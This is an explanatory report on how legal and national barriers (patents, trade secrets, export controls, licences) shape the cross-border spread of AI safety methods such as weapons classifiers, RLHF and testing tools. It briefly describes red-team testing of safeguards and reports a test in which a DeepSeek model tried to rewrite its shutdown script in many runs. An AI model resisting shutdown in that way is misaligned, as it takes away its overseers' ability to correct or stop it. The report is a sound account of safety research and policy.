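# How National Borders Affect the Spread of AI Safety Methods

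## What an AI safety method consists of and what it needs to cross a border

An AI safety method is a technique for making an AI system behave as intended or resist misuse, or for testing and monitoring it for danger. Examples include training a chatbot to refuse certain requests and testing how much a model knows about making pathogens. Companies and research groups in a few countries develop most of these methods, while developers in many more countries build or adapt the systems that need them. Diffusion is the spread of a method to those other developers, and it is complete only when they use the method, not when they have just read about it or downloaded it.

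What happens at a border depends on what exactly is crossing it. A safety method can take five forms:

- a published idea
- code
- a trained component or dataset
- know-how, meaning practical knowledge that the method needs and that no paper or patent sets down
- model access, meaning the ability to query or examine an AI model without receiving a copy of it

The owner of a method can release it in one form and hold it back in another, and often does.

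### A weapons classifier in its five forms

One example of an AI safety method is a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, as a spam filter sorts email. This classifier checks what a user types to a chatbot and what the chatbot writes back for help with weapons, and it cuts off the exchange if the content looks dangerous.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US company Anthropic builds such a system. The developers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted topics, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model that has not been trained to refuse then writes sample questions and answers on both kinds of topic. The developers expand this set by translating the samples, rephrasing them and imitating known tricks for getting round safeguards.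 They then train two more language models on this material. One checks the user's input, and the other scores the chatbot's answer word by word as it appears and stops it if the score passes a threshold. In automated tests, the chatbot with classifiers refused over 95% of attempts to trick it, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased computing by 23.7% and refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

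That account is the method as a published idea, and anyone can read it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), presented at a leading machine-learning conference, describes a later version by Anthropic's researchers that needs less computation.

The code consists of the programs that generate the samples, train the classifiers and connect them to the chatbot. Code alone may do very little. Mozilla.ai, for instance, offers a small open program for running Llama Guard, Meta's family of safety classifiers. According to its documentation page, *Llama Guard*, the program formats a conversation and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe. Meta's trained model, which is licensed separately, does the classifying.

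The third form is a trained model of this kind, which consists of weights, the numbers that training produces. The model described in NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview*, for example, has 12 billion weights and checks both text and images.

Data can be harder to replace than weights. Anthropic built a nuclear version of the classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's models, then gave the company a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations from talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial test prompts, NNSA checked how the classifier labelled them, and the two repeated the cycle. The finished classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries in the test and raised no false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic,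 DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the classifier labelled the other 5.2% benign. Another company could train its own classifier but could not easily write the list of indicators, which Anthropic's announcement does not include.

Know-how includes where to set the threshold and which harmless topics trigger the alarm. Developers deliberately withhold some of it. Sharma and colleagues state in a footnote that they omit certain details to protect the system's security. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is a redacted version of an internal document. The company says it removed passages mainly because they were proprietary or could help attackers. The risk of helping attackers would remain a reason to withhold details even if Anthropic had no commercial interest in secrecy.

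Model access matters most for testing, because nobody can tell how well a safeguard works without attacking a system that has it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes access that crossed the Atlantic. The company gave the AI Security Institute, a British government body, and its American counterpart several early versions of its classifiers, along with chatbot models ranging from unprotected to fully protected. It also shared details of the safeguards' design, a record of known weaknesses and the specific requests that its policy prohibits. A good deal of know-how therefore travelled with the access, under a voluntary agreement. Knowledge also came back when the testers found a flaw that led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards.

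### The laws that apply

Five legal terms recur wherever a safety method meets a border.

A **patent** gives its owner an exclusive right over an invention, which may be a product or a process. The right generally lasts 20 years from the filing date, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Under a rule called territoriality, it generally holds only in the country or region that granted it, and the owner usually has to go to court there to enforce it.

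Copyright protects how an author expresses something, and WIPO lists computer programs and databases among the works it covers. It does not cover ideas, procedures or methods of operation. An engineer abroad can therefore read the paper and write new code without infringing copyright, though copying Anthropic's code without permission may infringe it.

A **trade secret** is commercially valuable information that the law protects only while its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished know-how and private code, training data and weights can qualify, but they lose this protection once published.

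An **export control** is a rule requiring government permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or person. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that academics working with colleagues in rival countries may have to consult the US Commerce Control List, which includes encryption software. The owner of a method cannot waive such a rule, because only the government can grant permission.

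**TRIPS** is the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which governments negotiated between 1986 and 1994. According to the WTO's *Intellectual property*, it first brought the subject into the multilateral trading system. It sets minimum standards for seven kinds of right, and the US patent office's *Trade-related aspects of IP rights* lists patents, copyright and trade secrets among them. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, reprinted in UNCTAD's *Copyright Works*, also contains the limit on copyright described above.

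### Whether a safety method is a public good

Scientists and officials often call AI safety a global public good. In economics, a public good is non-rival, meaning one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep others from using it. Private companies tend to supply too little of such goods because they pay the full cost but cannot charge everyone who benefits.

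*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) tests how far AI safety fits the category of a public good. It illustrates the usual four categories of goods with international examples. A stable climate is a public good. Ocean fish are a common good, open to all until the stock runs out. A satellite network is a club good, which serves many users at once but can exclude non-members. An oil reserve is a private good, both rival and excludable.

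The main distinction Blomquist and colleagues draw is between the outcome of safety work and the tools that produce it. If chatbots everywhere stop helping people build weapons, everyone is safer, including people in countries that contributed nothing. That outcome is a public good, but the tools may not be. Blomquist and colleagues count computing power, research money and specialised staff as both rival and excludable, and they expect some governments to keep safety tools private to hold a technological lead. Some of those tools also make AI systems more capable, which gives governments another reason to hesitate to share them.

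Blomquist and colleagues are more hopeful about knowledge. They argue that intellectual property may restrict a safety advance for a time, but that the advance ends up influencing practice across the field, where open preprints and open-source software have been the norm. This argument is persuasive for published ideas but much weaker for the NNSA's list of indicators, which was never going to be published openly. A norm of openness also lasts only as long as companies choose to follow it. Blomquist and colleagues allow for this objection. They observe that the expertise needed to apply safety knowledge stays concentrated in particular institutions and regions, and they list as an open question whether patents and trade secrets make it possible to exclude others from the benefits of some safety tools.

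The weapons classifier gives a mixed answer, which depends on the form:

| Form | Does one user's share reduce another's? | Can the holder shut others out? |
|---|---|---|
| Published idea | No | Hardly, except through a patent in the countries that granted one |
| Code | No | Yes while it is private; after release, only through licence terms |
| Trained component or dataset | No | Yes, through secrecy, government classification or licence terms |
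| Know-how | Partly, because teaching takes up experts' time | Yes, by leaving it unpublished |
| Model access | Partly, because testing takes up computing and staff | Yes, by refusing or withdrawing it |

Only the published idea comes close to being a public good. Code and trained components are closer to club goods, as are the chatbots they protect. *Beyond Private or Public* (2025) makes the same point about language models in general. They can serve millions of people at almost no extra cost per user, but their owners can restrict access.

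Anthropic said it would share its approach to the nuclear classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models. The forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* describes a programme to develop shared understandings of nuclear threats, tests and safeguards. A developer outside the forum may learn little more than that the classifier exists and roughly how it works.

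### Four conditions for diffusion

A developer abroad will use a safety method only if four conditions hold. The developer must have a legal right to use the method. Whoever sends the method abroad must have permission where the law requires it. The developer must also know enough to make the method work. Finally, it must have both a reason to adopt the method and the means to do so. The weapons classifier can fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other three.

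A company may have the means to use a safety method but lack the legal right. For example, a software company in Munich that wants to screen text and images with Llama Guard 4 might have the engineers and hardware, and it can download the model. But Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for multimodal models, those that handle images as well as text, from any company whose principal place of business is in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 is a multimodal model built on Llama 4, so the exclusion appears to cover it, although Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* does not mention Llama Guard 4 by name.

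Oddly, the same FAQ allows a company based outside the EU to sell European customers a product that contains the multimodal models, and to have staff in its European office work on them. The Munich company's customers could therefore get the protection from a competitor based outside the EU. The Munich company could use the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3, which the restriction doesn't cover, and either leave images unscreened or find another tool to screen them.

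A safety method may also fail to cross a border because the holder of a necessary part isn't permitted to share it. A South Korean developer that wanted the nuclear classifier, had skilled engineers and faced no patent would still need the indicators, which NNSA prepared at a level of classification that allowed it to share them with Anthropic. Anthropic presents the project as a blueprint for "any AI developer" to follow in partnership with NNSA, but its announcement does not discuss whether a foreign developer could become a partner. NNSA would have reason to be cautious because, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, testing models for knowledge of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons involves security information that could leak to the other country. A government with its own nuclear expertise could write a substitute list of indicators, but few governments have that expertise.

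Suppose next that a developer in Nairobi has only the published papers. Sharma and colleagues print full constitutions, the formula they used in training and the templates that present each task to the classifier. A competent team could build something from these, but it would lack the experience of running the system, which the published record suggests matters a lot. Anthropic's early prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. Once in use, the nuclear classifier wrongly flagged conversations about news from the Middle East. Anthropic found that a second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. A new team would probably make similar mistakes, and those mistakes would affect real users.

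A start-up in Jakarta may have the right, the permission and the knowledge to adopt a method, but lack the means or a reason to do so. Cost used to be the most obvious obstacle, since few small companies would accept a computing bill almost a quarter higher. But Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the newer system adds only about 1% to computing costs and refused only 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of use.

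However, this saving depends on access to the chatbot's internal activity, because the newer system first screens every exchange with a low-compute probe that reads it. A start-up that rents its chatbot from another company normally cannot see that activity, and is also unlikely to have a model without refusal training to write the samples. Ready-made classifiers avoid both problems but have other gaps. For example, Meta trained version 3 of *Llama Guard* for eight languages, and Indonesian is not among them.

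Even a company with the means to adopt the classifier may see little reason to do so, because it would bear the whole cost while the benefit, a slightly lower chance of an attack somewhere in the world, would go mostly to other people. Blomquist and colleagues expect companies and states to underinvest in safety for this reason. They also describe some safety problems as "weakest link" problems, in which unsafe development in any one place creates risk for everyone. Weapons screening looks like one of these, because a user blocked on one chatbot can try another.

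## How far safety methods have already spread

The more developers adopt weapons screening, the fewer other chatbots a blocked user can turn to. Nobody keeps a register of which developers use which safety methods, so researchers count papers, patents and published test results instead. Many of these counts track knowledge of the methods, which is easier to observe than their use. A laboratory in Hangzhou might read every paper on refusal training and apply none of them, or test its models thoroughly and publish nothing.

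### Knowledge in papers and patents

Researchers in the United States and China collaborate on AI more than researchers in any other two countries, and their joint work includes safety. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors on American researchers' AI safety papers and has stayed ahead since. But American researchers wrote a large majority of their safety papers without foreign co-authors. The yearly figures leave out 2023 and 2024, for which the data were incomplete, so they cover little of the period after October 2022, when the US government restricted exports of advanced chips to China.

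Co-authorship is a narrow measure of spread, because most people who learn a method from a paper never write one with its authors. But co-authors also see the failed experiments and discarded settings, so writing a paper together probably spreads more know-how across a border than downloading one does.

A second kind of evidence comes from patents, which list earlier related patents. Economists often treat these citations as signs that knowledge has passed from one inventor to another. *Owning the Intelligence* (Santarlasci, Rungi and colleagues, 2025) counts citations to AI patents granted between 2010 and 2023. Chinese patents cited American ones 137,950 times, while American patents cited Chinese ones 26,331 times. Patents from the European Union cited American AI patents nearly three times as often as the EU's own.

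To find out what drives these flows, Santarlasci and colleagues used a gravity model, which economists adapted from physics to explain trade. In Newton's law, two bodies attract each other more strongly if they are heavy and less strongly if they are far apart. Here a country's "mass" is mainly its stock of AI patents, and distance is one of several possible obstacles. In simplified form:

expected citations from A to B = constant × (A's AI patents)^a × (B's AI patents)^b × (distance)^d × other factors

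The exponents come from the data. If d is −0.6, for example, a distance 1% greater goes with about 0.6% fewer citations.

In the simplest version of the model, doubling the distance between two countries goes with about a third fewer citations. Adding national income and research spending does not weaken the relationship. But once the model also includes each country's AI patents and the similarity of their patent portfolios, doubling the distance goes with only about 5% fewer citations. Much of the apparent effect of distance was a difference in how much AI research countries do.

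Shared institutions do not measurably increase citations between countries. Countries with related legal systems do not cite each other significantly more than other countries do, and neither do pairs of EU members. Countries with a regional trade agreement cite each other about a quarter less, other things being equal. Countries with a common official language cite each other about 56% more in the version that includes AI patents.

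Santarlasci and colleagues conclude that capability and specialisation matter most, but their results support the claim about capability better than the one about specialisation. A 1% larger stock of AI patents in the citing country is associated with about 0.8% more citations, and a 1% larger stock in the cited country with about 0.6% more. By their reading, a 1% greater similarity between the two countries' portfolios is associated with only 0.06% more.

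These results cover AI patents in general, including those for driving and factory inspection, and a citation does not prove that anyone used the invention. Patent examiners also add citations that the inventor may never have seen. The model has no variable for crossing a border, so it cannot be used to estimate how much less knowledge flows abroad than at home. In the raw counts, patents mostly cite others from the same country. Among citations to the five largest patenting economies, about 80% of those in American patents went to other American patents, and about 73% of those in Chinese patents went to other Chinese patents. Language and professional networks could produce this pattern without any legal barrier. Quality may matter too, since about 37% of Chinese AI patents had received no citations at all, compared with about 15% of American ones.

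### Human-feedback training, from paper to product

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a safety method that developers in several countries went on to use. A model produces two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. A second model learns from many such choices to predict which answer people will prefer. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

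Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI in California and DeepMind in London, published the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to collect. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size that wasn't. OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained with a similar method, later that year, about five years after the first paper.

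After that the method spread quickly. Anthropic published its own version in 2022, along with a large set of human judgements that anyone could download. Meta described its use of RLHF when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. Two months later, Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) described a Chinese chatbot trained with RLHF. By early 2024, DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France had both reported using direct preference optimisation, a simpler variant from Stanford University that learns from the same kind of human choices without a separate scoring model. Zhipu, the Beijing company now called Z.ai, published a detailed account of its own RLHF system that spring.

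Developers in China and France were using RLHF or a close relative within two years of OpenAI's 2022 paper. This was easy partly because the recipe and some of the data were public. Developers could also start from existing models, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* notes that many Chinese laboratories initially built on Meta's open models. Above all, RLHF made chatbots much more useful, which gave companies a commercial reason to adopt it. A gain like this, produced as a side effect of a safety method, is called a capability spillover.

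That reason also limits what the case shows about safety. The people choosing between answers can reward politeness, accuracy, refusal to help with weapons, or loyalty to a government's preferred opinions. A developer in any country can adopt the whole procedure and use it almost entirely to satisfy customers.

### What developers publish and what they do

Methods that bring no such commercial gain have spread much less evenly. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compares leading developers twice a year. For Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded it. Three of the practices they examined are especially relevant here:

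- A safety framework sets out which dangers a company will look for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous.
- A behaviour specification describes how the company intends its model to act.
- Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack, for example.

| Developer | Home | Safety framework published | Behaviour specification published | Dangerous-capability results published |
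|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | UK, US-owned | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | US | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | US | Yes | No | Yes, with large gaps |
| Z.ai | China | No | No | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek | China | No | No | No |
| Mistral | France | No | No | No |

A company's nationality exactly predicts whether it has safety frameworks and tests, but not whether it has a behaviour specification. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published a detailed specification. Google and Meta had still published nothing comparable a year later, although they work in the same language and often hire from the same pool of engineers. OpenAI has placed its specification, a rule book of about 28,000 words, in the public domain, so any company in the world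 may copy it.

The grades also vary widely within countries. On a scale where 4.0 is an A, the five US-owned companies average about 1.8 and the three Chinese ones about 0.7. But the American scores range from 2.66 for Anthropic to 0.65 for xAI, which scored below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral came last with 0.33, although it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's most extensive AI law.

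CyberGym, a public set of 1,507 tasks about software vulnerabilities, has spread to China as a test of ability but not as a safety practice. Anthropic uses it to judge how dangerous its models might be. The Chinese developer Z.ai ran it on its GLM-5 model and published the score, 43.2%, as evidence of the model's ability and not as part of any risk assessment.

The table became out of date on 3 December 2026, when DeepSeek published a summary of its own risk policy. The policy's main concerns are cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. Google DeepMind's framework covers similar areas. According to Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), DeepSeek also sorts unreleased models into three tiers. Models in the lowest tier are weaker than the best model whose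 weights anyone can download, those in the middle tier equal or beat it, and those in the top tier match the most advanced models of any kind. An internal ethics committee must approve the release of weights for models in the middle and top tiers.

DeepSeek's policy probably drew on an American idea indirectly, through Chinese organisations. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, both Chinese. When a method enters a country through a local organisation, it can spread there without foreign citations, so counting those citations can miss it. It is also unclear how DeepSeek will apply the policy when a release is commercially important.

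Counts of published tests have a similar weakness. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 31 of them (3.6%), according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results published at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. Without the same count for American and European companies, we also can't tell whether Chinese companies publish results less often.

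Some Chinese safety testing happens out of public view. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, tested 15 models from three companies in 2025 and found serious risks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* says that most of the reported results are anonymous, so readers often can't tell which models did badly.

### Two free testing tools

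Governments have also released free safety tools. In May 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, released Inspect, a program for building and running tests of AI models. The user supplies tasks, chooses how the model should attempt them, for instance with a web browser or a command line, and picks a scoring method. The same month, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, which the country's media and technology regulator set up, released Moonshot. It combines ready-made benchmarks with tools for attacking a chatbot by hand, and is partly meant for companies that build products on other people's models.

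Inspect has users abroad. The Vector Institute in Canada helps maintain a shared library of tests for it. In the United States, the research group Epoch AI uses it to run benchmarks, and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, recommends it for new projects over METR's own earlier tool. These are mostly specialist testers, however, and their choice of software is weak evidence of what developers do before releasing a model.

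There is less public evidence of Moonshot's use. The foundation worked on it with companies including IBM, and agreed to develop common safety benchmarks with MLCommons, an industry group based in the United States. These partnerships show interest, but not regular use. Nobody has a full count of either tool's users, because anyone can download the code without registering or reporting how they use it.

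Both tools have licences that let anyone use and change them, so they meet the first of the four conditions for diffusion almost everywhere. A developer who still does not use them probably has a reason other than licensing.

### Why a gap in use does not prove a border effect

A Chinese or French company may lag behind an American one for reasons unrelated to national borders, the most obvious being weak incentives. Patents and export controls cannot explain why xAI did so much worse than Anthropic, another American company, and no licence requirement stops Google from publishing a behaviour specification.

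Safety priorities also differ between countries. The Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China on assessing the most extreme risks from advanced AI. Chinese companies must, however, file their algorithms with the government, label AI-generated content and pass security assessments before offering a service to the public. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities began building a new safety benchmark in 2026, covering risks such as data leaks and hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. A company whose safety staff work on these problems may look negligent in a comparison focused on biological weapons, as an American company might in one based on Chinese rules.

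Cost can also keep a smaller company from running safety tests it knows how to run. Anthropic brought in nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to probe one model's knowledge of weapons. OpenAI compared its model's answers on laboratory procedures with those of 19 people with doctorates.

Comparing models by nationality partly measures openness, because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their weights, and most leading American ones are not. A company can add filters to its own chatbot, but those filters are not included with the downloaded weights. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* reports that in a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down in 40% of runs without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them. Whitehead (2026) reports in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between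 AI Models* that a safety tracker launched in December 2026 found that open-weight models behaved worst as autonomous agents.

To isolate the effect of the border, a researcher would need to compare developers who are alike in all these respects but face different barriers to the same method. Meta's licence comes close to allowing such a comparison, because it appears to bar EU companies from Llama Guard 4 but not from the text-only versions of Llama Guard 3. It would also help to examine developers' running systems instead of their public statements.

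Suppose a researcher surveyed similar software companies in Munich and in Zurich, which is outside the EU. In this invented example, 50% of the Munich companies and 60% of the Zurich ones use the text-only classifier. The licence could not explain that gap of 10 percentage points, because it lets both groups use the tool. If 10% in Munich and 40% in Zurich used Llama Guard 4, the gap would be 30 points, and the extra 20 would be a reasonable estimate of the licence's effect. The estimate would be wrong if Munich companies had some other reason to avoid screening images, so the researcher would also have to check how many of them handle images.

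The same approach could work between the United States and China, using a free tool such as Inspect as the baseline. If Chinese developers used Inspect about as often as American developers but lagged in using an export-controlled method, the control would be a likely cause. If they lagged equally on both, removing the control would probably change little.

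## Patents that stop at the border

Patents are the easiest legal barrier to map because anyone can look up where they are in force. A patent applies only in the countries it covers, so an inventor who wants protection in ten countries needs a patent that has effect in each of them, and has to start applying soon after the first filing. In any country the inventor leaves out, a developer may use the method without asking or paying.

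### From a first filing to a family of patents

Suppose Anthropic had applied for a US patent on its weapons classifier on 15 January 2025, about two weeks before publishing its paper on the classifier. There is no sign that it applied, but real applicants face the same deadlines.

The first filing sets the priority date. Patent offices decide whether an invention is new by comparing it with what was public before that date. Under the Paris Convention, an 1883 treaty, the applicant has twelve months to file in other member countries, which treat the later applications as if they were filed on the priority date. A paper published in the meantime, even the applicant's own, does not count against the later applications.

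A year is a short time to choose countries, hire local attorneys and pay for translations, so many applicants get more time by filing a single international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which WIPO administers. A patent office searches for earlier work that might defeat the application, and WIPO publishes it. The application never becomes an international patent, so the applicant must then ask each country or region for a patent separately.

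| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 15 January 2025 | Anthropic files in the United States, which sets the priority date |
| 15 January 2026 | Last day to file abroad, or to file an international application, and keep the priority date |
| About July 2026 | The application becomes public |
| 15 July 2027 | Last day to pursue the international application in Brazil and most other countries |
| Mid-August 2027 | Last day to pursue it at the European Patent Office |

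Each office examines the application under its own law and may grant it, narrow it or refuse it, whatever the others decide. The European Patent Office examines each application once on behalf of about 40 countries. The owner then chooses where the granted patent should take effect, and can cover most of the European Union with a single "unitary" patent. All the patents and applications on one invention make up a patent family.

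A developer in São Paulo could read this application from July 2026, but would have to wait up to another year to learn whether Anthropic wanted a patent in Brazil.

Inventors seek patents for most AI inventions only in their home country. WIPO's *Patent Landscape Report* on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, found 54,358 patent families published between 2014 and 2023. Inventors in China accounted for more than 38,000 of them and inventors in the United States for about 6,300. WIPO does not report what share of each country's inventions had applications abroad, but its totals set rough limits. Inventors worldwide filed about 7,700 international applications. Even if all of those had come from China, about four-fifths of the Chinese inventions would have had no international application.

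A similar calculation works for filings in particular countries if we assume that nearly all inventors file at home. About 10,700 of the families included a US application. Subtracting the American inventions leaves about 4,400 from the rest of the world, so at most about 12% of the Chinese inventions reached the US patent office. About 40,000 families included a Chinese application, roughly 2,000 more than the number of Chinese inventions, so at most a third of the American inventions reached China. The true shares must be lower, since Japanese and Korean companies also file in both countries. The European Patent Office received only about 3,100 of these applications from the whole world.

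### A classifier patented in the United States and Europe but not in Brazil

Suppose next that the American and European offices grant the patent, but Anthropic lets the Brazilian deadline pass. The developer in São Paulo can build the classifier, run it and sell it to Brazilian customers. It can work from the American or European patent, which has to explain the invention well enough for a skilled person to reproduce it. The Brazilian government would not need a compulsory licence, which permits the use of a patented invention without the owner's consent, because there would be no Brazilian patent. Anthropic normally could not apply in Brazil later, because by then its own paper would count against a new application.

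If the developer sells the classifier to American customers as software they install on their own machines, those customers use the patented system in the United States. Anthropic could sue them, and probably the developer too. The same applies in Germany if the European patent has effect there.

If the developer keeps the classifier on servers in São Paulo and American customers reach it over the internet, whether this use infringes Anthropic's patent depends on how the patent is worded. In 2005 a US appeals court ruled on the BlackBerry email service, which passed messages through a relay in Canada. The court held that American customers had used the patented *system* in the United States, but that using a patented *method* infringes there only if every step takes place in the country. A patent on the screening system might therefore cover the São Paulo servers, while a patent on the steps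 of screening a conversation might not.

American law lets the owner of a patented process block imports of products made with it, even if they were made in a country where the process isn't patented. In 2003 the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers physical goods but not information. A trained classifier is a file of numbers, so a patent that covered only the training procedure would probably not stop someone from importing the weights.

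An American start-up would be worse off than its Brazilian competitor, because it would need a licence to use the classifier at home. But if the Brazilian developer wanted to sell one product everywhere, it would need a licence for the American market too. Keeping a separate version for that market costs money, and a cautious company might leave the classifier out of every version. A patent in a few large markets can therefore discourage use in countries where it has no legal force.

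### What three patent offices accept

Anthropic might not be able to get both patents, because patent offices disagree about when software is an invention. The TRIPS agreement requires WTO members to offer patents in all fields of technology, but it does not define "invention".

In the United States, the main obstacle is a rule against patenting abstract ideas. The Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not make it patentable and the applicant must add something inventive. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), an appeals court applied this to AI and rejected patents that only used standard machine learning on a new kind of data. A classifier that is just a standard language model trained on text about weapons looks vulnerable to the same objection.

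An improvement in how a model learns has a better chance of being patented. Later in 2025, a panel that included the US patent office's director overturned the rejection of a Google DeepMind application for a way to train a model on new tasks without losing its ability at earlier ones. The panel treated this as an improvement to the technology itself.

Nvidia has had a harder time patenting an invention much closer to the weapons classifier. In June 2022 it applied for a US patent called "Neural network-based language restriction", which involves prompting a language model to write examples of forbidden text. According to the case record held by IP Author, a patent-research service, Nvidia rewrote all 30 claims (the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers) in March 2026. The examiner still wasn't persuaded that they were patentable, objecting that the idea was ineligible and that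 earlier work had anticipated parts of it.

European patent law excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", but mentioning a computer is enough to get past that exclusion. The European Patent Office examiner then asks whether the invention is an inventive solution to a *technical* problem, disregarding any features that do not help to solve one. Under the office's guidelines, a neural network that detects irregular heartbeats is acceptable, but classifying documents purely by what the text says is a linguistic purpose, not a technical one. The weapons classifier does something close to that, so the European patent in the example is the less likely of the two. Anthropic's lawyers might do better with the newer version, which uses the chatbot's internal activity to save computation, if they could link the saving to how the hardware works.

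China does not grant patents for "rules and methods for mental activities", which include an algorithm with no application. An applicant must also show that the invention uses technical means to solve a technical problem and produces a technical effect. Under China's examination guidelines, an AI algorithm can meet this standard by improving a computer's internal performance, for example by making the hardware process data faster. An application that presented the classifier as a way to screen conversations with less computation might therefore succeed in China after failing at the European Patent Office.

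### How a published paper blocks later patents

A patent applies only in the country or region that grants it, but the invention must be new compared with everything made public anywhere in the world. A paper posted in London can therefore defeat a patent application in Brasília or Tokyo. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" made its version of RLHF public in 2017, so nobody can now patent what it describes, although later improvements may still qualify.

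Countries differ in how they treat an inventor's own earlier publication. The United States and Brazil give inventors a year after publishing to file. Europe gives them almost no grace period, with narrow exceptions such as a leak by someone abusing their trust, and China's exceptions are nearly as narrow. A laboratory that posts a paper before filing usually can't get a patent in Europe or China, but it can still get an American one if it files within a year.

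Publishing a method is a cheap way to keep it free for everyone. Filing for a patent costs money in each country, while a single paper prevents later patents on the same method in all of them. But it doesn't block patents that someone else applied for earlier, and applications normally stay secret for their first 18 months.

### What the leading developers own

OpenAI published its early methods and did not patent them. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) found no patent filings by the company itself before mid-2022. PatentVest, which sells patent analysis, counts 69 patent families in OpenAI's name. OpenAI filed 49 and acquired the other 20 with two start-ups, a chip designer and a database company. PatentVest estimates that the 69 families describe only about 35 distinct inventions, because it often counts the American and international versions of an invention separately.

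PatentVest also states that none of these patents covers an alignment method, meaning a way of making a model behave as its developers intend. That is hard to square with its own list, which includes

- a classifier that flags sexual, hateful or violent content and material about self-harm
- a tool that removes personal information from text
- an automatic check on whether custom assistants built by users follow OpenAI's policies
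- a safeguard for AI agents that reads the agent's description of its next action and blocks it if it looks dangerous

All four are safety methods in the ordinary sense, even if none of them changes a model's underlying goals. PatentVest may be using "alignment" narrowly, but a filing it leaves out contradicts even the narrow claim. IPqwery's database entry on OpenAI's filings, *Openai Opco, LLC*, lists an invention called "Deliberative alignment of language models to comply with policies" under 2025. The entry shows that OpenAI has sought a patent but doesn't show whether any office has granted one. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes the method, which trains a model on the text of its safety rules and teaches it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models.

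For developers abroad, it matters whether a company applied for a patent before publishing its method. OpenAI published deliberative alignment on 20 December 2024. If it filed its first patent application before then, it could still have sought patents in Europe and China. If it had not filed by then, it had a year from publication to apply in the United States but was too late almost everywhere else.

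OpenAI probably published its content classifier too early to patent it in Europe. The method in *A holistic approach to undesired content detection in the real world* (2024) first appeared as a preprint in August 2022. OpenAI's American patent application on the classifier became public in 2024, which normally means a first filing between mid-2022 and mid-2023, so the preprint most likely came first. To the extent that the two describe the same method, OpenAI could get a patent in the United States but not in Europe. PatentVest's list is consistent with this, since it shows no foreign version of the content classifier, the personal-information tool or the policy check. OpenAI did include its safeguard for agents in an international application, which kept open the option of patents abroad.

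Anthropic owns far fewer patents, and it bought nearly all of them. Lumenci's *Anthropic Patent Portfolio Analysis* (2025) counted 61 patents and applications in September 2025, only one of which Anthropic had originally filed. PatentVest says that one covers an agent that operates a computer, and traces the oldest of the others to IBM. Lumenci's list covers the United States, China, Britain, Japan, Germany, Australia and South Korea, plus seven international applications. It includes no patents or applications in Brazil, India or any African country.

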